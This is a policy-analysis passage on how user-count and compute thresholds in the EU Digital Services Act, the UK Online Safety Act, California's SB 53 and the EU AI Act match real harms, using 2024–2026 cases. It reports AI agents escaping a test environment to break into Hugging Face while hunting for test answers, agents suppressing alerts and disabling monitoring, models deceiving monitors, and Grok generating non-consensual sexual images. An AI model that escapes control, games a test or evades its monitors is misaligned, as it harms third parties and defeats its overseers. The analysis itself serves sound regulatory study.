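Once a service reaches 45 million users, the Commission designates it, using the company's figure or other evidence. The service then has four months to start meeting the heavier duties. Besides the yearly risk assessment, outside audit and data access for researchers, it must assess risks before launching features that could change them, act on the findings, and publish an archive of advertisements. The Commission's list, updated on 6 November 2026, has 28 designated services (25 platforms and three search engines).

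The Commission can designate a service quickly. Neither Temu nor Shein ran a marketplace for other sellers in the EU when legislators adopted the act in 2022. Shein reported 108 million users in February 2024, and the Commission designated it that April.

### Disputes over the count

Several services have tested the rules, either in court or by reporting figures that were hard to interpret.

| Service | Monthly EU users | Difficulty | Position in late 2026 |
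|---|---|---|---|
| Zalando | 83 million at designation; 26.8 million for other sellers' goods in its latest figures | Which visitors to count | Designated; appeal filed |
| Telegram | 41 million in early 2024 | Whether the figure was accurate | Not designated |
| Stripchat | Below 45 million, according to the Commission | Its audience was too small for the tier | Designation ended in May 2025 |
| WhatsApp | 51.7 million for its Channels feature | Private messages don't count | Designated in January 2026 |
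| ChatGPT | 159.1 million | Whether a chatbot is a search engine | Designated in August 2026; heavier duties due around the end of the year |

Zalando sells its own clothes alongside those of partner companies, and only the partners' listings make it an online platform. It estimated about 30 million relevant users from the partners' share of sales. But Zalando couldn't tell which of its 83 million visitors had seen a partner's listing, so the General Court let the Commission count them all, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *The General Court dismisses Zalando's appeal* (2025). The court also rejected the argument that a risk test would be fairer than a numerical threshold, reasoning that a marketplace of that size can expose a significant part of the population to dangerous or illegal products.

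The court accepted that such a broad definition would lead some platforms to overestimate their audience, but saw no problem because designation depends only on whether a service is above the threshold. Overestimating makes no difference to Amazon's designation, since it has 181 million users, but it can decide the outcome for a company whose estimates fall on both sides of 45 million. In effect, the court preferred designating some services needlessly to missing some that should be designated. Zalando appealed to the Court of Justice in November 2025, and its latest count for partners' content would put it well below the threshold if the judges accepted that measure.

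The method for counting users is also under dispute. The Commission charges designated services a yearly fee based partly on their user numbers, which it calculated for 2023 from estimates by two analytics firms, SensorTower and Similarweb (*TikTok Technology v Commission*, 2025). TikTok and Meta challenged their fees, and the General Court annulled them because the Commission should have set out its method in formal legislation. The court left the fees in effect for a year while the Commission did so, but the Commission has appealed. Brandstätter (2026), in *EU platform user-counting rules create legal uncertainty beyond Big Tech*, reported in August that the lack of a clear method could determine whether smaller and hybrid services cross the threshold.

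Telegram reported 41 million users for the six months to February 2024, 9% below the threshold of 45 million. That August the Commission's research centre was trying to work out the true number, according to Mezha's *The EU is checking whether Telegram concealed the number* (2024). In its next update, Telegram said only that it had significantly fewer than 45 million users. In February 2025 Virkkunen (2025), the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, told the European Parliament that Telegram was not designated and that Belgium's regulator supervised it. Telegram was still not on the Commission's list in November 2026.

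One service just below a threshold is not evidence of bunching. Telegram is mainly a messaging app, and private chats don't count toward the threshold, so its figure could be accurate even if far more Europeans use the app. The Commission likewise counted only WhatsApp's Channels, which broadcast to a wide audience.

Stripchat, a live pornography site, is the only service on the list to have lost its designation, and its heavier duties ended four months later. The Commission opened proceedings against the site on the day it removed the designation, and it continued the case afterwards, issuing preliminary findings in March 2026. Other services are close to the threshold of 45 million users. XNXX, another pornography site, reports exactly that number, and Roblox would drop below it if its audience fell by 3.5%.

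ChatGPT's designation depended on what kind of service it was. OpenAI declared about 120 million EU users in October 2025, far above the threshold, but the Commission took ten months to designate it, compared with two for Shein. The act's heavier duties cover online platforms and search engines, and a chatbot is not obviously either. According to PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026), the Commission classed ChatGPT as a search engine because it searches the web to answer some questions. In Britain, Ofcom registered only the search function and said that this was not a finding about the rest of the chatbot.

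### Serious harm from small services

The clearest case of a harmful small service is an online suicide forum that campaigners have linked to more than 130 deaths in Britain. Ofcom (2026) found guides to suicide methods there. Some were years old, and the forum's operator had pinned or reposted many of them. Several coroners' reports mention the forum.

Even if the forum had 100,000 British users, which is probably far too high, 130 deaths would be one for every 770 users. At the same rate, a service with 34 million users would have about 44,000 deaths. The comparison overstates the forum's effect, because people who were already suicidal sought it out and some would have died without it. But a count of users doesn't show the forum's high concentration of vulnerable people.

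Small message boards have also been involved in terrorist attacks. The gunmen who killed a total of 75 people in Christchurch, Poway and El Paso in 2019 all posted on a board called 8chan shortly before they attacked. New York's attorney general concluded in 2022 that another board, 4chan, had radicalised the man who murdered ten Black people in Buffalo that year.

Large platforms also played a part in the same attacks, giving the attackers most of their reach beyond the approving audience on the small boards. The Christchurch gunman broadcast the killings on Facebook, which then removed 1.5 million copies of the video in 24 hours. He later told New Zealand's Royal Commission that YouTube had influenced him far more than extremist sites had.

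Supposedly small services that host sexual images made without consent can draw large audiences. Researchers led by Catherine Han of Stanford studied MrDeepFakes, a site for fake pornographic videos, and counted about 43,000 videos of some 3,800 people, with more than 1.5 billion views in total. The site closed in May 2025 after a company stopped providing a service it depended on. Size doesn't separate dangerous services from safe ones here either, since users of X, a designated platform, made sexual images of real people with its chatbot Grok in early 2026.

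### Britain's categories

In 2023 the House of Lords amended the Online Safety Bill so that the government could put a service in Category 1, the strictest tier, because of its features alone. Its supporters had small, dangerous sites in mind, and the government accepted the amendment. But the act also required ministers to consider how easily, quickly and widely content spreads on a service, which makes large services more likely to be included. The 2025 regulations kept a minimum of 7 million British users, even for services with the riskiest features. Samaritans, a suicide-prevention charity, and the Molly Rose Foundation, set up by the family of a girl who took her own life, objected that suicide forums would escape Category 1.

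Ministers also worried that the thresholds would cover too many services. In July 2024 one of them, Maggie Jones, called a meeting about "outliers" that might fall into Category 1, including Google Maps, Amazon and eBay, according to a request reproduced in Ofcom's *Freedom of Information request* (2026).

Wikipedia is another service the thresholds might have caught needlessly. Bradley-Schmieg (2026), in *Wikipedia escapes Category 1 designation under the UK Online Safety Act*, argues that Category 1 would force the site to set up identity checks and restrict contributors who declined them. Bradley-Schmieg is a lawyer for the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia and challenged the regulations in court in May 2025. The High Court dismissed the case that August, but warned that its ruling was no "green light" for rules that would significantly impede Wikipedia. It said the government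 might have to consider changing the regulations if they did.

The case delayed the register of services by about a year, according to Slaughter and May's *OSA categorisation*. When Ofcom published the register in July 2026, Wikipedia was not in Category 1. It is on a watch list for services with at least 75% of the required users, and services on that list have no extra duties. In the EU, Wikipedia has 151 million users and has been in the top tier since 2023.

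Ofcom's *Register of categorised services* puts 11 services in Category 1, including Facebook, TikTok, X and Quora. None is a pornography site. Category 2B, which covers services with private messaging and more than 3 million users, includes Pornhub alongside the exercise app Strava, the car-sales site Autotrader and Uber Eats. The categories are hardly credible as a ranking of danger, but they are easier to defend as a way of assigning duties. Category 2B mostly requires reports on safety measures, so including many services unnecessarily does little harm.

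### Baseline duties and their limits

Defenders of the thresholds say that small services are not exempt, because the duties to deal with illegal content and protect children apply to services of any size. Ofcom also set up a team for small but risky services in 2024, and the first service it investigated under the act was the suicide forum.

The extra Category 1 duties would probably have done little about the suicide forum. They include offering adults tools to avoid some legal but harmful content, offering identity checks and applying the service's own terms consistently. Someone looking for a suicide forum is unlikely to switch on a filter, and an operator who pins suicide guides would not care much about applying terms consistently. Ofcom already had the rule it needed, on illegal suicide content, and found in May 2026 that the forum had broken it.

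Enforcement was the problem. Ofcom fined the forum's American operator £950,000, and the operator did not pay by the June deadline. It did block British visitors, except those who hide their location with a VPN. Ofcom could not ask a court to make internet providers block the site, because that requires continuing non-compliance, and an unpaid fine alone is not enough. In July, Ofcom announced that it had no further legal options under the act.

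Baseline duties work better on a business that wants to keep its British customers. In September 2026 Ofcom (2026) fined a pornography provider £700,000 for having no age checks and £30,000 for not answering a request for information. The provider added the checks. By contrast, 4chan sued Ofcom in an American court in 2025.

Rules that cover services of every size also burden those that pose little risk. *Can the Online Safety Act be fixed?* (Smith, 2026) lists chilling effects on small, low-risk forums among the critics' complaints. A risk assessment that costs Facebook almost nothing relative to its income may take a volunteer several weekends, and the harm it could prevent on a gardening forum is close to zero. Such a forum often fails the condition p > C/(rM) even for a light duty, while the suicide forum meets it for a heavy one, although both have small audiences.

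In the EU, a service's size also determines who enforces the rules. The Commission supervises the largest services on the heavier duties, and national regulators supervise the rest. PPC Land reports that Germany's regulator acted on 1.3% of the complaints it received in its first year. That figure doesn't show how many complaints had merit, but smaller platforms may face weaker enforcement as well as fewer duties. The defence that baseline duties already bind everyone is legally correct, but it is too optimistic about enforcement.

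### What the heavier duties have changed

Most of the evidence comes from the first group of services because the EU's heavier duties have applied to them since 2023. The clearest effect came in April 2024, after TikTok launched an app in France and Spain that rewarded people for watching videos. The Commission objected that TikTok had not first assessed the risk of addiction, which only designated services must do. Two days after the Commission threatened to suspend the rewards, TikTok suspended them itself, and in August it made a binding promise not to bring them back.

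The Commission has also fined three designated services a total of €870 million:

- X paid the smallest penalty, €120 million in December 2025, for failures in its advertising archive and other breaches.
- Temu's fine of €200 million in May 2026 was for not properly assessing the risks of illegal products on its marketplace. It came two years after designation.
- AliExpress received the largest, €550 million, in July 2026.

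The Commission has since accepted action plans from both X and Temu. Fines are evidence that the Commission enforces the duties, but not that the duties reduce harm.

A November 2025 report by the board of European regulators judged that large platforms' safety measures, such as automated detection of illegal activity and better screening of what children see, were proving effective, according to Agence Europe's *Commission identifies massive risks on online platforms*. *Identifying and assessing systemic risks and mitigation measures* (2026), a critique of the report, concludes that future editions should examine the risks and measures instead of summarising them. Without independent measurements, the board's favourable verdict is weak evidence that the measures work.

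Ofcom's *Report on content harmful to children* (2026), published in October, found no significant change in children's exposure to harmful content nine months after the child-safety duties began, according to a summary by the chair of the House of Lords' Communications and Digital Committee. This is discouraging for the baseline duties, although nine months is a short time. The finding cannot show whether extra duties on large platforms work, because most of those will not apply in Britain until 2027.

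Ofcom's chair, Ian Cheshire, told MPs the same month that X had changed its behaviour. X has also sent Ofcom its first quarterly report on how it handles suspected hate and terrorist content that users flag (Ofcom, 2026). Those changes came before the Category 1 duties, so the size threshold cannot explain them.

A better test would track the same harm on several platforms as they entered the EU's top tier at different times. Reddit and Roblox, which entered in August 2026, could serve as a comparison group for Snapchat and Pinterest, which entered in 2023. But companies also act before designation. Reddit restricted teenagers' chat in the EU in June, two months before it was designated, citing EU law. A study that measured changes only from designation would miss that restriction and underestimate the effect.

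### Where reach is a poor guide for AI

Audience size still matters for some harms from AI. If a chatbot gives bad medical advice or encourages lonely people to depend on it, the total harm grows with the number of users, much as it does for a social network. This is a good reason for the EU to treat ChatGPT as a very large service.

The number of users is much less useful when one of them can do great harm. Someone planning an attack will look for the model that helps most, as suicidal people found the forum, and may need only one success. An audience threshold would be favoured only if people chose models at random. In that case, if one person in 10 million would use an AI model to attempt mass murder, a chatbot with 200 million users would have about 20 such people, and a specialist model with 5,000 users would almost certainly have none.

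Some models have no reliable user count. Anyone can download an open model and run it privately, and the number of downloads doesn't show how many people use it or for what. A model can also be dangerous before it has any public users, as Astra may have been while OpenAI was using it only internally.

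## Case evidence from AI: who caused the incidents of 2025 and 2026, and which duties applied

AI models with no public users caused harm in July 2026. OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of two models in an environment that was supposed to be cut off from the internet. Agents (programs that carry out tasks with little human direction) running on those models escaped and broke into the model-sharing site Hugging Face. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that about 700 agents took part and that the attack lasted roughly two and a half days. Hugging Face concluded that the agents were looking for the answers to the test and had accessed five customer datasets. There were no reported injuries.

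According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it days later. More cases followed. Duball reports in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* that by the end of September OpenAI had sent notices to 100 outside organisations about misbehaviour by its models, and that the models had also got into government websites in Australia and the United States.

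*California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that California said the Hugging Face incident did not meet the reporting threshold in SB 53. Yet the incident was an attack by a leading company's own models, which seems to be what the frontier laws were written for.

### Which condition kept the incident outside SB 53

SB 53 could have excluded the OpenAI incident because of its 10^26 FLOP definition of a frontier model, the amount of harm, or the fact that OpenAI had not released the models. Press accounts differ on the reason. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) stresses that the models were still in testing. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) says SB 53's duty generally applies when an incident leads to injuries or damage.

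The wording of the act mostly settles the question. A developer must report a "critical safety incident", which can be any of four things:

- Someone gains access to a frontier model's weights (its trained parameters), alters them or copies them out, and a person dies or is injured as a result.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and does harm.
- The developer loses control of a frontier model, and a person dies or is injured.
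- A frontier model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test meant to provoke that, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

The intrusion didn't reach the degree of harm that the second and third items require. The second requires a catastrophic risk, and access to five datasets falls far short of 50 casualties or $1 billion of damage. The third doesn't apply because, although OpenAI lost control of its models, nobody died or was injured.

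Release would not have changed the answer, because the act defines a frontier model by its training, and its definition of catastrophic risk covers harm from a model's development as well as its deployment. Release matters for a different duty, the transparency report. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, a statement on behalf of 15 states, describes the model as released, although the California complaint places the agents in OpenAI's research environment.

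The compute threshold made no difference either, because even a model trained with 10^27 operations would have been exempt after an attack that hurt nobody. OpenAI has not published the training compute of the two models, so outsiders can't tell whether it was above 10^26 operations.

The fourth item is a closer call, because it doesn't require an injury. The complaint alleges that OpenAI's models conceal their misbehaviour and try to deceive monitors. OpenAI disclosed in October that agents used inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and switch off monitoring, according to Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*. If those agents ran on a model above 10^26, their behaviour looks more reportable than the Hugging Face attack did. It would still have to show a materially higher catastrophic risk, which the developer has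 to judge first. The state made its statement about the reporting threshold a month before that disclosure.

### The duties that did apply in California

Other parts of SB 53 still applied to OpenAI if, as seems very likely, it has trained at least one model above the threshold. It must publish and follow a framework that covers catastrophic risk from models used internally, including models that get around oversight. The risk summaries it sends the state must cover this too, according to the California Legislature's digest of the act.

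California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November. The complaint alleges that OpenAI failed to comply with its own internal policies. If those policies are in its published framework, the failure could violate SB 53, which carries a penalty of up to $1 million. But the complaint's title page cites two older laws, the Unfair Competition Law and the state's public-nuisance statute. Neither has a compute or revenue threshold, so they apply to OpenAI as they do to any other business.

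The older laws may be a weaker deterrent. Xinhua reports that the state is asking for $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants. OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing. If a court treated each as one violation, the penalty would be

80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000

A court might instead count each misleading statement or each person misled, which could produce a far larger sum. The state also wants the profits from the alleged violations and an order to change OpenAI's practices, which probably matter more to a company of this size. The allegations are unproven. An OpenAI spokesperson told Boone that the suit singles out one company for a problem every major AI lab has identified.

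Two days later the state released *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, a report that Governor Newsom had ordered in September. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) lists its main recommendations as wider incident reporting, independent testing at every stage from training to deployment, baseline standards for all AI companies, and powers to shut down dangerous models and limit AI that builds its own successors. These suggest that the state also saw the main gap in what companies must report and when. They do not include a lower compute threshold, though baseline standards for all companies would make the existing threshold less important.

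### Why Europe received a report

OpenAI reported the intrusion to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argues that the act's reporting requirement covered this incident but might not cover future ones.

The EU act's definition of a serious incident also depends on harm, such as a death, serious damage to health or property, disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, but it sets no minimum of 50 casualties or $1 billion. The EU's voluntary code of practice, which explains how to comply, goes further by giving companies five days to make a first report of a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model, and it names cyberattacks as an example. OpenAI has signed the code, but Meta refused to. A similar attack by a Meta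 model might therefore be reportable only if it met the act's definition, and the theft of a few datasets might not.

The EU's lower compute threshold is also less likely to rule out a report. But the act regulates models that companies place on the European market. The Commission treats later versions of a model as the same model, so an experimental version of a product already on sale should be covered. It is less clear whether the act covers a model trained purely for research.

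OpenAI's report is fairly weak evidence that the duty has force, because OpenAI had made the incident public before 2 August, when the Commission could first fine anyone under these rules.

### The right company and the right model

Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar break-outs within days of OpenAI's disclosure, and Constantin reports that none of them triggered California's law. By 9 September Anthropic had described four incidents in which Claude models entered real outside systems during hacking tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. Google also confirmed that a Gemini model had entered real companies' systems during a test.

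All four developers have far more than $500 million in revenue, and all have probably trained at least one model above 10^26 operations. The law therefore covered the right companies, but it is much less clear whether it covered the models involved.

| Case | Developer covered by SB 53? | Model above 10^26? | Harm that SB 53 counts? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face, 2026 | Almost certainly | Unknown | No |
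| Anthropic's four incidents, 2026 | Almost certainly | Depends on the model | No |
| Meta's and Google's tests, 2026 | Probably | Unknown | No |
| Sexual images made with Grok, 2026 | Yes | Unknown for the image generator | No |
| "Nudify" websites | No | No | No |
| ChatGPT and a teenager's suicide, 2025 | Yes, but before the law took effect | Probably not | A death, but no clear loss of control |
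| Character.AI and a teenager's suicide, 2024 | Probably not, and before the law took effect | Probably not | A death, but no clear loss of control |

Because the duty to report an incident depends on the model, a covered company can have many models whose incidents it need not report. Suppose a company has trained one model with 2 × 10^26 operations and nine with 6 × 10^25, and all ten are equally likely to escape and injure someone. The company would have to write and publish a safety framework, but it would have to report only the incidents involving its largest model, on average one in ten.

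Anthropic may be in roughly this position, since one of its co-founders said that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 took less than 10^26 operations to train. This has made no practical difference so far, because none of the incidents met the harm threshold, but it would matter if one injured somebody.

### Grok and "nudify" apps

Most of the harm from AI in 2025 and 2026 did not involve escaped models. In late December 2025, users of X began asking its chatbot Grok to undress people in photographs, and Grok often did. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok made about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, of which about 23,000 appeared to show children. X had sued the group in 2023 and the group is critical of X, but even a tenth of its estimate would mean a very large number of victims.

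xAI, which makes Grok, is the company most clearly above California's compute threshold, because Epoch AI puts both Grok 3 and Grok 4 well over 10^26. That didn't help here. Grok's image generator is a separate system from the language model, and humiliating somebody with a fake photograph is neither a bodily injury nor a catastrophe under SB 53. The audience-size tier was more useful. X is a designated platform under the EU's Digital Services Act, so the Commission could open proceedings in January 2026 over whether X had properly assessed the risks of adding Grok's features.

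Small websites had been selling the same service for years. Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, examined 85 nudify sites in 2025 and found that together they averaged 18.5 million visitors a month, or about 218,000 per site. All 85 combined would be well below the EU's threshold of 45 million, even if every visitor were European.

They are even further below the compute thresholds. Many such tools build on freely downloadable image models such as Stable Diffusion, whose first version took about 150,000 hours on Nvidia A100 chips to train. At the A100's full speed of 3.12 × 10^14 operations a second, that is at most

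150,000 × 3,600 × 3.12 × 10^14 ≈ 1.7 × 10^23 FLOP

or about a six-hundredth of California's threshold. No plausible compute threshold would catch these tools without also catching a huge number of harmless ones.

Laws that depend on what someone did with a model, with no size threshold, have done better. San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 16 nudify sites in 2024 under the Unfair Competition Law, which the state later used against OpenAI, and several of the sites shut down or blocked local visitors. The federal Take It Down Act of 2025 made it a crime to publish sexual images of people without their consent, including fakes, and since May 2026 it has required platforms to remove such images within 48 hours of a request.

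Reach still matters for this kind of harm. People had to seek out nudify sites, while Grok produced the same kind of images in replies to ordinary posts, where the victim's acquaintances would see them.

### Chatbots and young people

In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had guided him to suicide. Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, discussed the case with Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and said he was "encouraged" by the company's response, according to Bloomberg Law's *California AG Encouraged by OpenAI's Stance on Chatbot Harms* (2025). A mother in Florida had already sued Character.AI, a start-up whose chatbots play fictional characters, after her 14-year-old son's death in 2024. Character.AI's revenue was then far below $500 million. The company settled the suit in January 2026.

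One case involved one of the largest AI developers and the other a fairly small one. SB 53 was not yet in force when either death occurred, and it probably wouldn't have applied even if it had been. The Raine case concerned GPT-4o, which Epoch AI's 2025 list did not place above 10^26 training operations, the law's threshold. A chatbot that answers a distressed teenager badly is also not obviously out of its developer's control.

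The number of users is a better guide than compute to the total harm of this kind. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. With 800 million weekly users, that is about 1.2 million people a week. Nobody knows how often the chatbot made things worse or how often it helped. If it did harm in one such case in 10,000 (an invented figure), it would harm 120 people a week. A service with 20 million weekly users and the same rates would harm three people a week.

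But the rates may not be the same. A service that sells emotional attachment to teenagers is likely to attract a larger share of vulnerable users than one that people mostly use for homework and emails, as the suicide forum did. California dealt with this in a separate law, SB 243, which has applied to companion chatbot operators of any size since January 2026. It requires them to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, and to regularly remind users they know to be minors that they are talking to a machine.

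### Hacking and fraud with AI

Criminals and spies have used both the best commercial models and free ones. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that one criminal had used Claude to steal data from at least 17 organisations and extort them. Three months later it reported that a group it believed to be backed by the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about 30 targets and had succeeded against a few. Anthropic estimated that Claude had done 80 to 90% of the work. Both cases fit the assumption behind the compute thresholds, that the most capable models attract serious attackers.

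In 2025, researchers at the security company Cato Networks found that one of the chatbots sold to criminals as WormGPT ran on Mixtral, an open model from the French company Mistral, and that another was a disguised version of Grok.

The comparison is lopsided because Anthropic found its cases by searching activity on its own servers and then published them. A similar attack with a downloaded model would leave no such record, so the public list of AI-assisted attacks probably overstates Claude's role. It may also understate the role of products from companies that look less carefully or publish less.

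Fraud is even harder to attribute. In the best-documented case, from early 2024, an employee of the engineering firm Arup transferred about $25 million after a video call with fake versions of colleagues. Investigators have not publicly named the software the fraudsters used. Cloning a voice or a face takes a small model compared with a modern chatbot, so a compute threshold would probably not have covered the software.

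### What the incident databases can and can't reveal

The AI Incident Database, run by a non-profit, turns news reports into entries that name the alleged developer, the organisation or person who used the system, and those harmed. Stanford University's AI Index counted 362 incidents in that database for 2025, up from 233 in 2024.

It is hard to count how many entries involve a developer covered by the frontier laws. The database doesn't record training compute, and many entries about scams and deepfakes name no developer, because victims rarely find out which tool was used. Suppose, as an invented example, that 30 of every 100 entries name a covered developer, 35 name another company and 35 name nobody. The covered share would then be anywhere from 30% to 65%, depending on who made the unidentified tools.

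The share involving a covered model must be smaller, since covered companies also have models below the threshold. The share that SB 53 would require anyone to report is smaller still. None of the incidents in the table above clearly qualifies for reporting, though they are well-known cases and not a random sample.

OpenAI's records suggest that the databases miss many incidents. By November the company had acknowledged more than 80 losses of control to investigators but had publicly disclosed only 27, according to Xinhua's account of the complaint. A database built from public reports could have included at most a third of them. This bias makes large developers look better than they are. Reporting bias can also make them look worse, because a strange answer from ChatGPT is more likely to make the news than the same answer from an obscure app.

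Counting entries also treats very different harms as equal. The Grok episode produced perhaps 3 million images but might be one entry or a handful, and a single wrong answer from a chatbot can also be an entry. The databases are good evidence that developers of all sizes cause harm, but poor evidence of how that harm is divided among them.

Official reports won't fill the gap quickly. SB 53 exempts critical incident reports from California's public records law, so journalists can't request them. The Office of Emergency Services must publish anonymised summaries every year from January 2027, but these will cover only incidents that meet the law's narrow definition.

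### Rare catastrophes and everyday harms

Defenders of the frontier laws can say that most of these cases don't show the laws failing, because the laws weren't meant to prevent them. SB 53 is about catastrophes, as MultiState (2025) notes. Fake nude photographs, scams and bad advice need other laws, and California has passed several.

That reply is right about nudify sites and mostly right about companion chatbots. It is weaker for the EU, whose definition of systemic risk includes large-scale serious harm to public health, safety and fundamental rights. It fails completely for the Hugging Face attack, because SB 53 lists both autonomous cyberattacks and models that evade their developer's control as routes to catastrophe. The attack followed one of those routes, though it fell far short of a catastrophe.

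The state also had reasons to want to know about it. According to a California State Assembly analysis, the reporting system would ensure that "severe or high-risk events" are tracked. AGORA's copy of the act includes a finding that timely reports let the government respond when advanced capabilities emerge. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, describes the law as a way to generate evidence about AI risks for later policy. Given that aim, the harm condition looks like a mistake, because the most useful evidence comes too late if reporting waits for harm.

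Near misses are useful partly because a lack of catastrophes is weak evidence about the risk. If n independent trials produce no catastrophe, the chance of one per trial could still be as high as about 3/n, with 95% confidence. For the 33 models that Epoch AI listed above 10^25 FLOP in mid-2025, that limit is about 9% per model. A 9% risk would justify the $2 million duty in the earlier invented example, where the cut-off was 2%, but the record is also consistent with zero risk. The absence of catastrophes so far is therefore poor evidence that the thresholds are too strict or that they are working.

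OpenAI's 80 incidents would give a tighter limit of about 4% per loss of control. That limit is still optimistic, because the incidents came from similar models at one company, and later models will be able to do more damage once they escape. Regulators could learn more from the details, such as how long each escape went unnoticed and what stopped it. American pilots have reported near misses to a NASA-run system since 1976, long before anyone could have estimated those risks from crashes alone.

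There may also already have been near misses involving catastrophic misuse. California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), which commissioned the November report, refers to several apparent attempts by individuals to make biological weapons with AI products. SB 53's reporting duty also doesn't cover an attempt that fails and hurts nobody, whatever model the person used.

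## Comparison of rules that adjust or supplement a fixed threshold

Lawmakers can keep a threshold and still deal with its errors by changing the number, tying it to the largest current model, allowing exceptions, adding a second condition, or placing duties on the whole company. By late 2026, American politicians and AI companies were arguing over most of these options.

### Changing the number

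Changing a threshold can correct its drift if someone has the power to do so in time. In the EU, the Commission can change the 10^25 threshold by a delegated act, a regulation that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states object within three months, or six if they ask for more time. *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026), from the technology-policy think tank Center for Data Innovation, notes that the AI Act mentions better algorithms and more efficient hardware as reasons for a change. Better algorithms are a reason to lower the threshold, while more efficient hardware is mostly a reason to raise it. The Commission had not changed the threshold by the end of July 2026.

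An earlier version of California's SB 53 would have given the Attorney General a similar power to adjust by regulation which developers the act covered. According to a California Legislature analysis, lawmakers replaced this power with a yearly report in which the Department of Technology can only recommend changes. The California State Assembly says the removal was one of several concessions to the bill's opponents.

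The department's first report is due by 1 January 2027. A bill that followed it would normally take effect in January 2028. If the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold a year, a threshold that was right on the day of the report would be three times too high when the bill took effect.

One argument for the slower route is that a regulator that can redefine whom it regulates may keep expanding its own authority. Another is that companies plan large training runs many months ahead. Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework (June 2026) proposes a compromise in which an agency reviews the criteria at least once a year, with legal safeguards against "overbroad discretion".

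In other fields, officials have mostly raised thresholds. They raised the limit on supercomputer exports 27-fold in six years and never lowered it, and American bank regulators have been raising their size thresholds since 2025. Firms above a threshold know what it costs them and complain, while people who might be harmed by a missed case usually don't know about it. An AI regulator under the same pressure would probably raise its threshold too, catching fewer ordinary systems but missing more dangerous ones.

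Even a perfectly timed change to a compute threshold can't correct the order in which compute ranks models. Any threshold that covers most of the Claude models of 2026 also covers Grok 3, which used more compute and is less capable.

### A threshold that follows the frontier

A frontier-relative threshold looks easy to administer in Kumar and Manning's forecast, *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*. Set at a tenth of the compute of the largest training run, it would catch a median of 14 to 16 models a year through 2028, with a 90% interval of 6 to 35. The number caught by a fixed threshold would grow each year.

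The count is steady because of how they build the forecast. They assume that about 90% of each year's training compute goes to models within a factor of ten of the largest. Suppose the largest run takes 15% of the year's compute and the average model in that group takes 40% as much as the largest, or 6%. The number of models is then

90% ÷ 6% = 15

The count doesn't depend on total compute, so it stays the same however fast the industry grows. It does depend on the share of total compute that goes to the largest run. If that share were 5%, the count would be 45 models, and if it were 50%, the count would be four or five. Kumar and Manning let the share vary between 5% and 50%. Their median is therefore stable largely because they assume that a handful of companies will go on dividing the compute in much the same way.

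A developer also can't be sure during a training run where the threshold will be when it releases the model. Suppose the largest known run is 5 × 10^26 FLOP, which puts the threshold at 5 × 10^25, and a company starts a run of 8 × 10^25. If a rival finishes a run of 10^27 before the company releases its model, the threshold rises to 10^26 and the duties no longer apply. A larger run by a rival can only free a developer from duties, so the worst outcome is that the developer takes some precautions the law turned out not to require, unless an earlier estimate of the largest run was too high and the threshold has to come down. A regulator could remove most of the doubt by publishing the threshold each January for runs that begin that year, but it would need to know the size of the largest run, which companies tend to keep secret.

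The more serious problem is that a threshold that follows the frontier rises while the compute needed for a dangerous ability falls. In the earlier example, the ability takes 5 × 10^26 FLOP today, and the requirement falls to a third each year. A threshold that starts at 10^26 FLOP and follows the frontier rises fivefold a year, so the ratio between the two shrinks by a factor of 15 a year, and they meet after about seven months. A threshold fixed at 10^26 FLOP would cover the ability for about a year and a half.

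If Sacks is right that the largest runs are now about 10^27, a threshold set relative to the frontier would already be 10^26 and would miss most of the Claude models released this year. Such a threshold is therefore a bad choice for anyone worried about a fixed dangerous ability.

The Center for Data Innovation wants Congress to direct the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that tests AI models, to write a definition that tracks AI capabilities and to update it regularly. This would cover capable models trained with less compute, but the definition would have to name the dangerous abilities. If it only required a model to match the best current ones, as the EU's definition of high-impact capabilities does, a model that could help make a weapon in 2026 would fall outside it once better models appeared, even though it could still help make the weapon.

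### Exceptions above and below the line

The EU allows exceptions in both directions. A provider whose model was trained with more than 10^25 FLOP can argue to the Commission that the model's particular characteristics mean it poses no systemic risk. The Center for Data Innovation describes the test as showing that the model is less capable than the most advanced ones. The test should get easier to meet as a model ages. GPT-4 was trained with 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the threshold, but its provider would now have little trouble showing that it is far behind the leading models. A working rebuttal process could therefore exempt many of the models that a low threshold catches needlessly.

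However, the provider supplies the evidence, and a weak test makes a model look harmless. For a rebuttal, each provider must also prepare a file of evaluations, and the Commission needs staff to read it critically.

In the other direction, the Commission can designate a model below the line. It can act alone or after an alert from its scientific panel of independent experts. Annex XIII of the act lists what it should consider:

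- the number of parameters, the training data and the compute
- the kinds of input and output the model handles
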